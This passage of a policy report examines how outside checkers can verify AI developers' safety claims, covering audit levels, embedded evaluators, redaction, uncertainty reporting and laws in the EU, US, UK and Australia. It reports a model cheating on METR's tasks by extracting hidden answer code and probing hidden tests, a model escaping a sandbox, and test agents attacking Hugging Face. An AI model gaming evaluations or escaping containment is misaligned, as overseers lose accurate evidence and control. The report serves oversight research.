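Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Nobody has carried out an audit at the two highest levels, so there is no record of how often one would miss a fault. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are loose. Several of its co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have experience of what an auditor needs but also stand to benefit from a larger market for audits.

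The levels describe the depth of an audit and do not grade the company. Auditors working at AAL-3 could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies embed teams of outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

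On 18 September, Anthropic announced Accenture as its first partner for embedded evaluation. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the evaluators will be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Accenture also has other significant commercial business with Anthropic. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter on the day of the announcement saying that such evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

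Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the furthest advanced. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that METR's access had begun. Reuters reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions.

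Anthropic plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly. The third tier, which includes METR, adds employee-like access.

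OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
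- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the evaluations that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot due to start in early December 2026, covering a handful of models, selected evaluations and a large number of transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. It will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least judge how much the refusals mattered.

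NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI has fallen far short of its promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but points out that they cannot read the company's internal chat and can talk only to some of its staff. He also objects that none of the four partners will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and the company and Transluce plan a longer assessment in early 2027, after the pilot.

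The access at OpenAI includes some of what AAL-2 requires, such as transcripts and safety case documents, but Transluce's six-week period is closer to AAL-1. METR's access at Anthropic goes further but would still not meet AAL-3, which requires full access to all models and several years of work by more than one auditor.

Access also does not give an evaluator the power to make a company act on the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She would add measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix any problems found. A body that grants safety approvals can impose that duty by withholding permission until the applicant has dealt with the findings.

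### Confidentiality and security

Companies object to showing outsiders this much mainly because competitors could profit from what a checker learns, and criminals or hostile states could use it or steal it. Anthropic gives both reasons why it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and cites details of computing power and training as an example of commercially sensitive information. The hypothetical operator could raise the same objections to sharing plans that show how to reach its hazardous material.

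The security concern is reasonable, because a checker that works with several companies is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in an August security update that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

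One remedy is for the checker to read the sensitive material in a secure room on the applicant's premises, using the applicant's computers, and take away only notes that the applicant has cleared. A break-in at the checker's offices would then expose less. But the checker has to travel, may not be able to use its own software, and cannot easily show a puzzling result to a specialist elsewhere. The applicant's computers could also record what the checker looks at. Transluce will work on devices that OpenAI provides, with permission to use some of its own tools.

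For material that is too sensitive even for a secure room, Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise it for the auditor. This protects the secret, but the auditor's evidence is then an AI output that someone has to verify. A checker who relied on a summary of the hypothetical test log would not know whether the summary had left out the open door.

Vetting reduces the risk that a checker's employee will leak or sell what they learn. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. But vetting delays the checker and gives it less control over its own team. An applicant could also use a vague security concern to keep out a persistent critic. A neutral body could do the vetting instead, or the approving body could require the applicant to explain each refusal.

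Limits on publication hinder the checker most because they restrict what it can prove to others. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who cannot see it cannot tell whether another expert would have reached the same view.

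METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Earlier in the year, four developers had let METR examine their most capable internal models. METR's report on that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The two assessments had different subjects, and a company's competitors would probably gain more from knowing how fast its research is accelerating than from knowing whether its agents misbehave. Redaction may therefore be heaviest where safety evidence and trade secrets overlap.

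OpenAI's agreements also restrict what Apollo and Transluce can publish. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours, but it weakens interviews, which are most useful for finding what the records omit. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The long-running model that got out of a sandbox was used only internally at the time.

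Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that trusted evaluators can make up for hidden evidence. She argues that the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is too young to have settled methods, and that companies do not yet make standardised claims an auditor could confirm or refute. Auditors must therefore rely largely on their own judgement, and other researchers cannot develop better standards if they never see the evidence behind it. Her argument is weaker for the hypothetical barrier, because established methods can detect a tracer outside a wall and a second team can repeat the measurement.

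The checker can avoid much of the conflict by giving its full report to the approving body and a redacted one to the public. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body receive full reports at AAL-3 and inspect the audit itself. If the approving body is a regulator, it can protect a trade secret and still ask a second expert to examine the evidence. The OpenAI committee is part of the organisation under assessment, so outsiders would still have to trust it to act on the findings.

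## How should uncertainty be reported to the body that decides?

Even a full report from an independent checker can mislead an approving body if the headline figure depends on a choice the body does not know about. METR (2026) faced such a choice in June, when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

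GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another it used trial submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR's result depended on how it scored these attempts.

| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
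|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative about a capable model, so it was not a neutral compromise. Someone who saw only the first row would probably take 40 hours as a cautious upper limit, although both of the other estimates are higher. The interval covers chance variation under one scoring rule, and the choice of rule mattered more.

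The hypothetical operator made a similar choice when it left out the five tests in which a sensor failed.

### The 95/95 criterion

Nuclear engineers have an established way to report an uncertain calculation. US rules limit the temperature of the metal cladding around reactor fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) if a pipe breaks and the reactor loses cooling water. Applicants cannot test this on a working reactor, so they simulate the accident with computer codes. NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) explains that, since 1988, applicants may use realistic calculations if they quantify the uncertainty and show a "high probability" of staying within the limits. In US practice, this means 95% probability with 95% confidence, or 95/95, according to Shockling's *Non-Parametric Order Statistics* (2015).

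To meet the criterion, an analyst runs the code 59 times, each time drawing random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break, and takes the highest temperature as the bound. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile, the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would not exceed. The chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%, so the analyst can be at least 95% confident that the highest temperature bounds 95% of the code's possible results. With 58 runs, the chance would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% limit.

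The general rule is Wilks' formula:

confidence = 1 − (share of outcomes covered)^(number of runs)

The method works for any number of uncertain inputs and any shape of distribution. The German nuclear safety institute GRS introduced it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017). Covering 99% of outcomes takes 299 runs, the same number of failure-free tests the operator would need to show a 99% containment success rate.

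Shockling, of the reactor company Westinghouse, tested the method on 2,725 simulated accidents whose 95th percentile was known to be 1,771°F. In 10,000 trial analyses of 59 runs each, the bound averaged 1,921°F, which is 150°F too high. Using 181 runs lets an analyst take the fifth-highest temperature instead of the highest, and this reduced the average excess to about 70°F. About 5% of the bounds were too low in both cases, but the shortfalls were smaller with 181 runs. More runs therefore help both the regulator, who worries about a bound that is too low, and the operator, who worries about one that is needlessly high.

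Pál and Makai object in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* that repeating the analysis can easily produce a higher bound. If both analyses use 59 runs, the second bound will be higher half the time. The 95% confidence already allows for this variation in a single analysis, but not for an applicant who picks the most favourable result. If an applicant ran five analyses and submitted only the lowest bound, the confidence would drop from 95% to about 78%. The approving body therefore needs to know how many analyses the applicant ran.

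The more serious limit is that 95/95 describes only the code's predictions. It covers the inputs the analyst varied, over the ranges the analyst chose, but not errors in the code. Shockling notes that the bound would apply directly to a real reactor only if the code were perfect, which it never is, so engineers add pessimistic assumptions. If a code always predicted temperatures 150°F too low, then on Shockling's figures roughly half of the 59-run bounds would be below the true 95th percentile. Nearly all of the 181-run bounds would be too, because a larger sample leaves less spare margin to offset the error.

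If the hypothetical operator simulated 59 releases with the inner door closed, the worst result would give no information about releases with the door open. The criterion also leaves 5% of outcomes without a bound. That may be acceptable for a pipe break that will probably never happen, but if a barrier has to contain 50 releases a year, two or three of them would fall in that 5% on average.

### What the report should contain

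The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks in the food chain. All its scientific assessments must state clearly which sources of uncertainty the assessors identified and how these affect the conclusion (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*). This gives the decision-maker an overall judgement as well as a list of caveats.

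*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detailed standard for reporting AI evaluations. It covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, though much of it would suit other hazards. It grades how well a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are.

An approving body should first ask for the numerator and denominator of each reported result, including every test that the applicant started and then excluded. It also needs the scoring rule and the date when the applicant chose it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows how much the rule can matter. OpenAI's report on o3 used a version of a virology test in which models selected one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no more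 capable. When the test's designers later required models to find all the correct answers to each question, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

If an AI system does the scoring, the report should include how often its scores agreed with human judgements. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample.

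The interval needs a confidence level and a statement of what it describes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, explains that the interval for the wider population is larger because it allows for the choice of questions. A clear difference between two models on the benchmark can therefore be unclear in that population. The operator ran ten scenarios ten times each, but the approving body wants to know about all similar releases, so the report to that body has to give the wider interval and explain how the tests depend on each other.

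The report should list the conditions that nobody tested. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to give results under important alternative conditions, such as different safeguards, or to state that they ran no such tests. NRC's 1989 guide says that analysts should generally not extend an empirical formula beyond the range of its data, and that if they extend a model this way, they should include the effect in the uncertainty.

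A list of 30 assumptions is of little use if the most important one is number 23, so the applicant should change each assumption in turn, record how much the result changes, and list the assumptions with the largest effect first. How much of this work is reasonable depends on the decision. EFSA's *Uncertainty Analysis Guidance* says the analysis should be proportionate to the needs of the problem.

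### Past predictions and dissent

A calibration record compares a model's earlier predictions with what happened. Suppose the applicant's model predicted a 99% chance of containment for each of 200 releases at another plant, and ten escaped. If the predictions had been accurate, about two would have escaped, so the approving body should distrust the model's next 99% prediction. The record must include every prediction, each made before the applicant knew the outcome.

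A short record proves little about very high probabilities, for the same reason that 100 physical tests prove little about them. The applicant can also keep a record of its intervals. If later measurements fall inside only 14 of its 20 published 95% intervals, the intervals are too narrow. Touzet and colleagues recommend calibrating expert judgement too, which an approving body could do by asking the experts questions with known answers.

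McCaslin and colleagues also ask developers to describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. An average would hide such a disagreement if four reviewers put the risk at 1% and a fifth put it at 11%, because the result would be 3%, the same as if all five had agreed on 3%. The fifth reviewer may have considered a problem that the others missed.

The approving body should also know who could change the report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it understood the review to be about confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block risk conclusions that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

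### The 99% claim, rewritten

The hypothetical application says the barrier will contain 99% of accidental releases. An honest version could begin: "The barrier contained 99 of 100 small releases with the inner door closed. Allowing for repeated scenarios, this supports a success rate of at least about 88% in those conditions. We have no test results for larger releases or an open door." A table would follow with the details.

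| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Numerator and denominator | 105 tests: 99 contained, 1 escape, 5 without a valid reading |
| Scoring rule | An escape is any release of which the outside sensors detect at least 1 gram; we excluded the 5 tests afterwards |
| Interval | At least 95.3% with 95% confidence, if the 100 valid tests are independent |
| Dependence | Ten scenarios, ten runs each; at least about 88% if the intraclass correlation is 0.3 |
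| Not tested | Releases over 50 grams; inner door open; ventilation failure |
| Assumptions, largest effect first | Correlation: the lower bound is about 93% at 0.1 and 73% at 1. Excluded tests: the measured rate is 94.3% if all five escaped. Door: the projected rate is about 97% if it is open in 2% of releases |
| Past predictions | None; we adjusted the model to reproduce these tests, so its 99% is not separate evidence |
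| Dissent | One of three reviewers would not approve any release size without tests with the door open |

The 88% is the lowest containment rate that is plausible under the stated assumptions. It is not a prediction that 12% of releases will escape, and the true rate may well be 99%.

### Best estimate or lower bound?

Suppose the approving body requires a containment success rate of at least 97%, and the barrier undergoes 100 independent tests. The body could approve the barrier if the measured rate, which is the best estimate, reaches 97%, which allows up to three escapes. Or it could require the one-sided 95% lower bound to reach 97%, which allows none. The table shows how often barriers of different quality would pass.

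| True containment success rate | Passes on the best estimate | Passes on the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 37% |
| 97% | 65% | 5% |
| 95% | 26% | 0.6% |

If the body decides on the best estimate, it will approve about a quarter of barriers that fail to contain 5% of releases. An applicant with such a barrier can also improve its chances by testing less. With only ten tests, the barrier would pass 60% of the time, because that is its chance of having no escapes. If the body decides on the lower bound instead, a good barrier becomes more likely to pass as the number of tests grows, so an applicant who chooses how much to test has a reason to test more.

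But with 100 tests, the lower-bound rule rejects nearly two-thirds of barriers with a true containment rate of 99%. Rejection can also be dangerous if the new process would replace an older one whose barrier contains only 90% of releases, because the worse barrier would stay in use. The applicant can make such rejections less likely by running more tests. With 500 tests, the rule allows eight escapes, and a 99% barrier passes about 93% of the time.

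The NRC has seen the drawbacks of excessive caution. Its 1974 rules prescribed pessimistic assumptions for cooling calculations, and later research found that the cladding would stay much cooler than those calculations predicted. According to its 1989 guide, the rules had restricted how some plants could operate without a safety benefit, and had diverted staff from safety problems to analyses they knew were physically unrealistic. The NRC then allowed realistic models, but still required a high probability of staying within the limits. It could relax the assumptions because years of experiments had measured how pessimistic they were, whereas an approving body has no such evidence for a new AI model.

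The right degree of caution depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. If wrongly approving a barrier would do 19 times as much harm as wrongly refusing one, approval is the better choice only when the chance that the barrier is inadequate is below 1 in 20. If the ratio is 999 to 1, the chance has to be below 1 in 1,000. The body also has to weigh its other evidence, because a confidence level is not the chance that the barrier is inadequate. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with thresholds set in advance, which would stop the required rate from shifting towards whatever the applicant achieved.

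### Approval in stages

The approving body can also grant a limited approval and use the results to decide on the next stage. It might let the hypothetical operator handle up to 50 grams for one year, with an alarm on the inner door and better sensors outside the barrier. The approval would then expire unless the operator supplied new evidence, including tests with larger releases if it wanted a higher limit. Without an expiry date, the body would have to find grounds to withdraw the approval.

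It would also set a trigger for an early review, such as a second escape within the year. With 50 releases a year, a barrier with a true rate of 99% would set it off by chance about 9% of the time. A 95% barrier would do so about 72% of the time, and an 88% barrier almost always. Reviewing after the first escape would catch 92% of barriers with a 95% rate, but also interrupt 39% of those with a 99% rate. Other triggers don't depend on an escape, such as a new version of the model or an alarm that shows the door is often open.

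Two items in McCaslin and colleagues' standard would help set these terms. Developers should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, preferably registering it before testing, which could supply a trigger. They should also predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, which could supply an expiry date. Reed and colleagues examined three developers' reports from spring 2025 and found no concrete statement of what evidence would have changed the developers' conclusions.

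Staged approval depends on being able to detect an escape, survive it and stop the activity. A leak of a mildly toxic powder may meet those conditions, but the first escape of a contagious virus could start an outbreak before anyone reviewed the approval. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies when the approval expires. For decisions like these last two, the approving body has to get its evidence before the first stage.

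## What do laws and proposals require, and what are the objections?

An approving body needs the power to demand evidence before an activity starts. By late 2026 several governments had passed or proposed rules on safety claims about advanced AI models. The rules differ on whether anyone outside the developer must check the claims, what the checker can see, whether the developer must state its uncertainty, and whether anyone can stop the activity.

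These rules treat the AI model as the hazard. They would not require anyone to test the hypothetical operator's barrier, even if a general-purpose AI model had produced the 99% projection. The plant's regulator would have to require that test, and it would need something like FDA's draft guidance for drugs to do so. The rules apply more directly when an AI developer claims that a sandbox will contain its agents.

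### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet these duties. Signing is optional, and developers can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

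A developer that signs the Code must normally appoint independent outside evaluators to test its model, in addition to running its own tests. It can skip the outside tests if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. This means that the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and that the new model scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Anthropic made a similar comparison when it decided not to write a new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8. Under the Code, it might have had to explain why that model's higher scores in two evaluations did not matter.

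The reference model may never have been tested by outsiders either. A model on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify if the developer knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

A developer can also go ahead without an outside test if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

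The developer must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its written reasoning, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safeguards, depending on the test. The Code gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, five times as long as SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries without their permission, so they can reuse private questions on the next model. After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

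The Code requires developers to add a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their tests, for the accuracy of similar assessments in the past, and for the chance that people or models will get around safeguards. Their report to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, must explain the assumptions behind the assessment and the foreseeable conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues looked for something similar in three developers' reports from spring 2025 and did not find it. Developers must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models, which would cover cases like Claude's work on its own tests.

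The developer can give its estimate of risk as a single word, such as "moderate", and decides how large a safety margin is appropriate. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an automatic grader had marked 10% of the outputs wrongly, five samples would include at least one of its mistakes only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it might not know that it needs them.

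A signatory decides for itself, using criteria it has written, whether a model's risks are acceptable. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it decides they are. It must send its report to the AI Office before it puts the model on the market, but it does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

### The Commission's own powers

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has received is insufficient or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the related power to request information as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office needs reliable information about a model to judge whether its developer is complying. Developers that give incomplete or misleading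 answers face fines.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these evaluations work. The European Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. It can also ask for all the access that the developer's employees have, or more. The table compares such an evaluation with one under the Code.

| | Outside evaluation under the Code | Evaluation by the Commission |
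|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluators | The developer | The Commission |
| When it happens | Before release, unless an exception applies | When the Commission decides |
| Access | Whatever is adequate for the test | Whatever suits the evaluation's aims, which can include everything an employee can use and more |
| Protection of queries | The developer needs permission to store or analyse them | The Commission can have the developer's logging switched off |
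| Who acts on the result | The developer | The Commission, which can impose fines |

In urgent cases, the Commission can order a model kept off the market before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the AI Act. The Commission could therefore be worried about a model and still lack grounds for an order. Market release is also the only example the regulation gives of what an order could prevent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so an order blocking release would not have stopped them.

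These powers come closest to the independent verification that an approving body would want, because the Commission chooses who does the checking and can act on the findings. But the Commission does not have to evaluate any particular model, so a developer could release several models and choose everyone who tests them.

### American states and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, relies more on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the dilemma behind this approach. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. It leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it empowers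 government bodies to verify their claims.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require any developer to hire one. It also does not prescribe how to report uncertainty or require a state agency to approve a release. In practice, verification depends on how much officials can learn from developers' own documents. Ziosi notes that California still has to settle which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The state will also need more capacity for evaluation.

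Another Californian bill, SB 813, deals with independent organisations that would verify developers' safety practices, and a further one, AB 1405, deals with a public register of AI auditors.

SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. Annual audits are better suited to checking a company's general practices than its individual releases. Anthropic published system cards for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.8 and 5 within the first seven months of 2026, so an annual auditor could have arrived after all three release decisions.

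President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would break its commitment without breaking any law.

### Proposals in Britain and Australia

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests most leading models before release, but only because developers let it. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act when its assessment differs from the developer's. The committee identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of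 independent verification of safety claims and insufficient controls on training, in-house use and containment.

A House of Commons select committee wants a new law in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. The regulator could require independent verification, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release, or suspend a service. Evaluators would get "meaningful access", and a material change in a model's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment.

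A power to pause tests would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but only if the regulator had jurisdiction over the company. The committee notes that most leading developers are based in the United States and China. A British regulator could more easily keep a foreign model out of Britain than stop a test in California.

A law that sets acceptable risks doesn't settle how the regulator should compare a developer's evidence with them. If ministers required a containment success rate of 97%, the regulator would still have to decide whether the best estimate of the rate or its lower bound must reach 97%. Inadequate barriers pass much more often when the regulator uses the best estimate.

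The government moved towards regulation during the year without committing to it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote that rules for most AI systems should apply where people use them. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that he told Reuters in August he would consider binding rules if the voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public. In a letter to the committee's chair on 23 September, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

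Twelve days after the committee's report, Prime Minister Andy Burnham answered it in part, though not formally. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. He asked companies to be transparent, which is weaker than the statutory access the committee wants. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and offered AISI's help with evaluations.

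Australia announced mandatory standards for frontier AI companies on 10 November. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), companies operating there would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new AI safety regulator would enforce the standards. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, which do not change the law by themselves. The committee envisages evaluators inside the companies with "employee-like access" to systems and activities.

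The Australian committee also suggests that developers of models trained abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. One thorough evaluation could then serve several countries, which would save money and spare a small regulator from negotiating access by itself. But those countries would all rely on the same evaluation, so they would share any mistake in it and lose the benefit of a second method.

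### Delay and cost

A common objection to outside checks is that they slow down useful technology. The British committee cites an estimate that AI could raise productivity growth enough to add up to £38 billion to the country's output each year. If a 20-day evaluation held up the whole of that gain, it would cost about £3 billion for each release. However, almost none of the gain depends on a single model, and people can keep using the previous one during the evaluation. The delay therefore costs only the extra benefit the new model would have provided over those four weeks, excluding any time the developer would have spent testing anyway.

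Developers already accept longer delays when they think the risk justifies them. In November, Anthropic postponed the next stage in the development of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV. A company that chooses its own delay can end it when a competitor gets close. A legal requirement would remove some of that competitive pressure, but only among the developers it covered. That limit is the strongest part of the objection for an American government that sees itself in a race with China.

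Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues that independent testing helps innovation because people adopt technology they trust. She cites a global survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. The survey shows a lack of trust, but not that evaluations would restore it or that wary people use AI less. She answers the concern about cost more convincingly, saying that governments could redirect existing technology subsidies and philanthropists could contribute.

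Audit fees are a small expense for the largest companies but a much greater burden for small developers. The simplest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would cost a tiny fraction of what Anthropic expects to invest in its partnership with Accenture. The Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help and report in less detail, but a company's small size does not make its model less dangerous.

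### Too few auditors

Only a few dozen organisations evaluate frontier models, and developers employ many of the people who could do the work. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go directly into the private sector, which pays more than universities can.

A legal duty to commission audits creates demand for auditors immediately, but training them takes years. If a law required many audits at once, companies might therefore get poor ones. Something like this happened in Gujarat, where the fees for most pollution audits would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

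The best reply to the shortage of auditors is that an audit duty with a later start date gives people a reason to enter the profession. Illinois has given them until 2028. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* describes a British project, announced in June 2026, to write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics for AI assurance, and to work out what information the checkers need. Neither measure guarantees enough auditors, but a government can count how many qualify before the duty begins and limit the first audits to the most dangerous models.

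Public bodies also need money to pay experts. The Associated Press reports that the American testing centre is allocated about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. Brundage and colleagues put the price of the deeper audits at several million dollars a year, so the centre's allocation would pay for audits of only a few companies.

The Code excuses developers who cannot find an evaluator, so a shortage of evaluators can weaken the requirement to use one. A developer that does not want an evaluator also has some reason to search half-heartedly. The Code limits this by requiring developers to search early, notify the candidates, and count a missing evaluation as uncertainty. But developers set their own safety margins, so the last requirement has little effect if a developer barely increases its margin.

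### Immature methods

A more fundamental objection is that nobody yet knows how to test for some of the dangers. In November AISI warned the prime minister that no reliable evidence shows existing methods are sufficient to oversee and control substantially more powerful systems, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If AISI cannot tell whether a model is controllable, a commercial auditor with less access and experience probably can't either. A law could also keep requiring today's tests after researchers have found better ones, and developers might then train models to pass the outdated tests.

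But the developer has to rely on the same immature science. If outsiders cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, the developer's assurance that it has none also deserves little weight. Whether immature methods favour release or delay depends on who bears the burden of proof. The Code requires a developer to determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds, so weak methods should count against release. They count in favour of release under a law that lets officials intervene only after they have shown a danger.

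The objection is also stronger for some claims than for others. Testing whether an agent can escape a sandbox is easier than testing what it would do years from now, because an escape leaves evidence that a second team can confirm. An evaluator could check a containment claim well and still learn little about the model's objectives. A law can allow for this by requiring a demonstrated result where methods exist, and access and raw evidence where they do not. The Code calls for "state-of-the-art" evaluations instead of naming particular tests, which lets the methods change, but people may disagree about what counts as state of the art.

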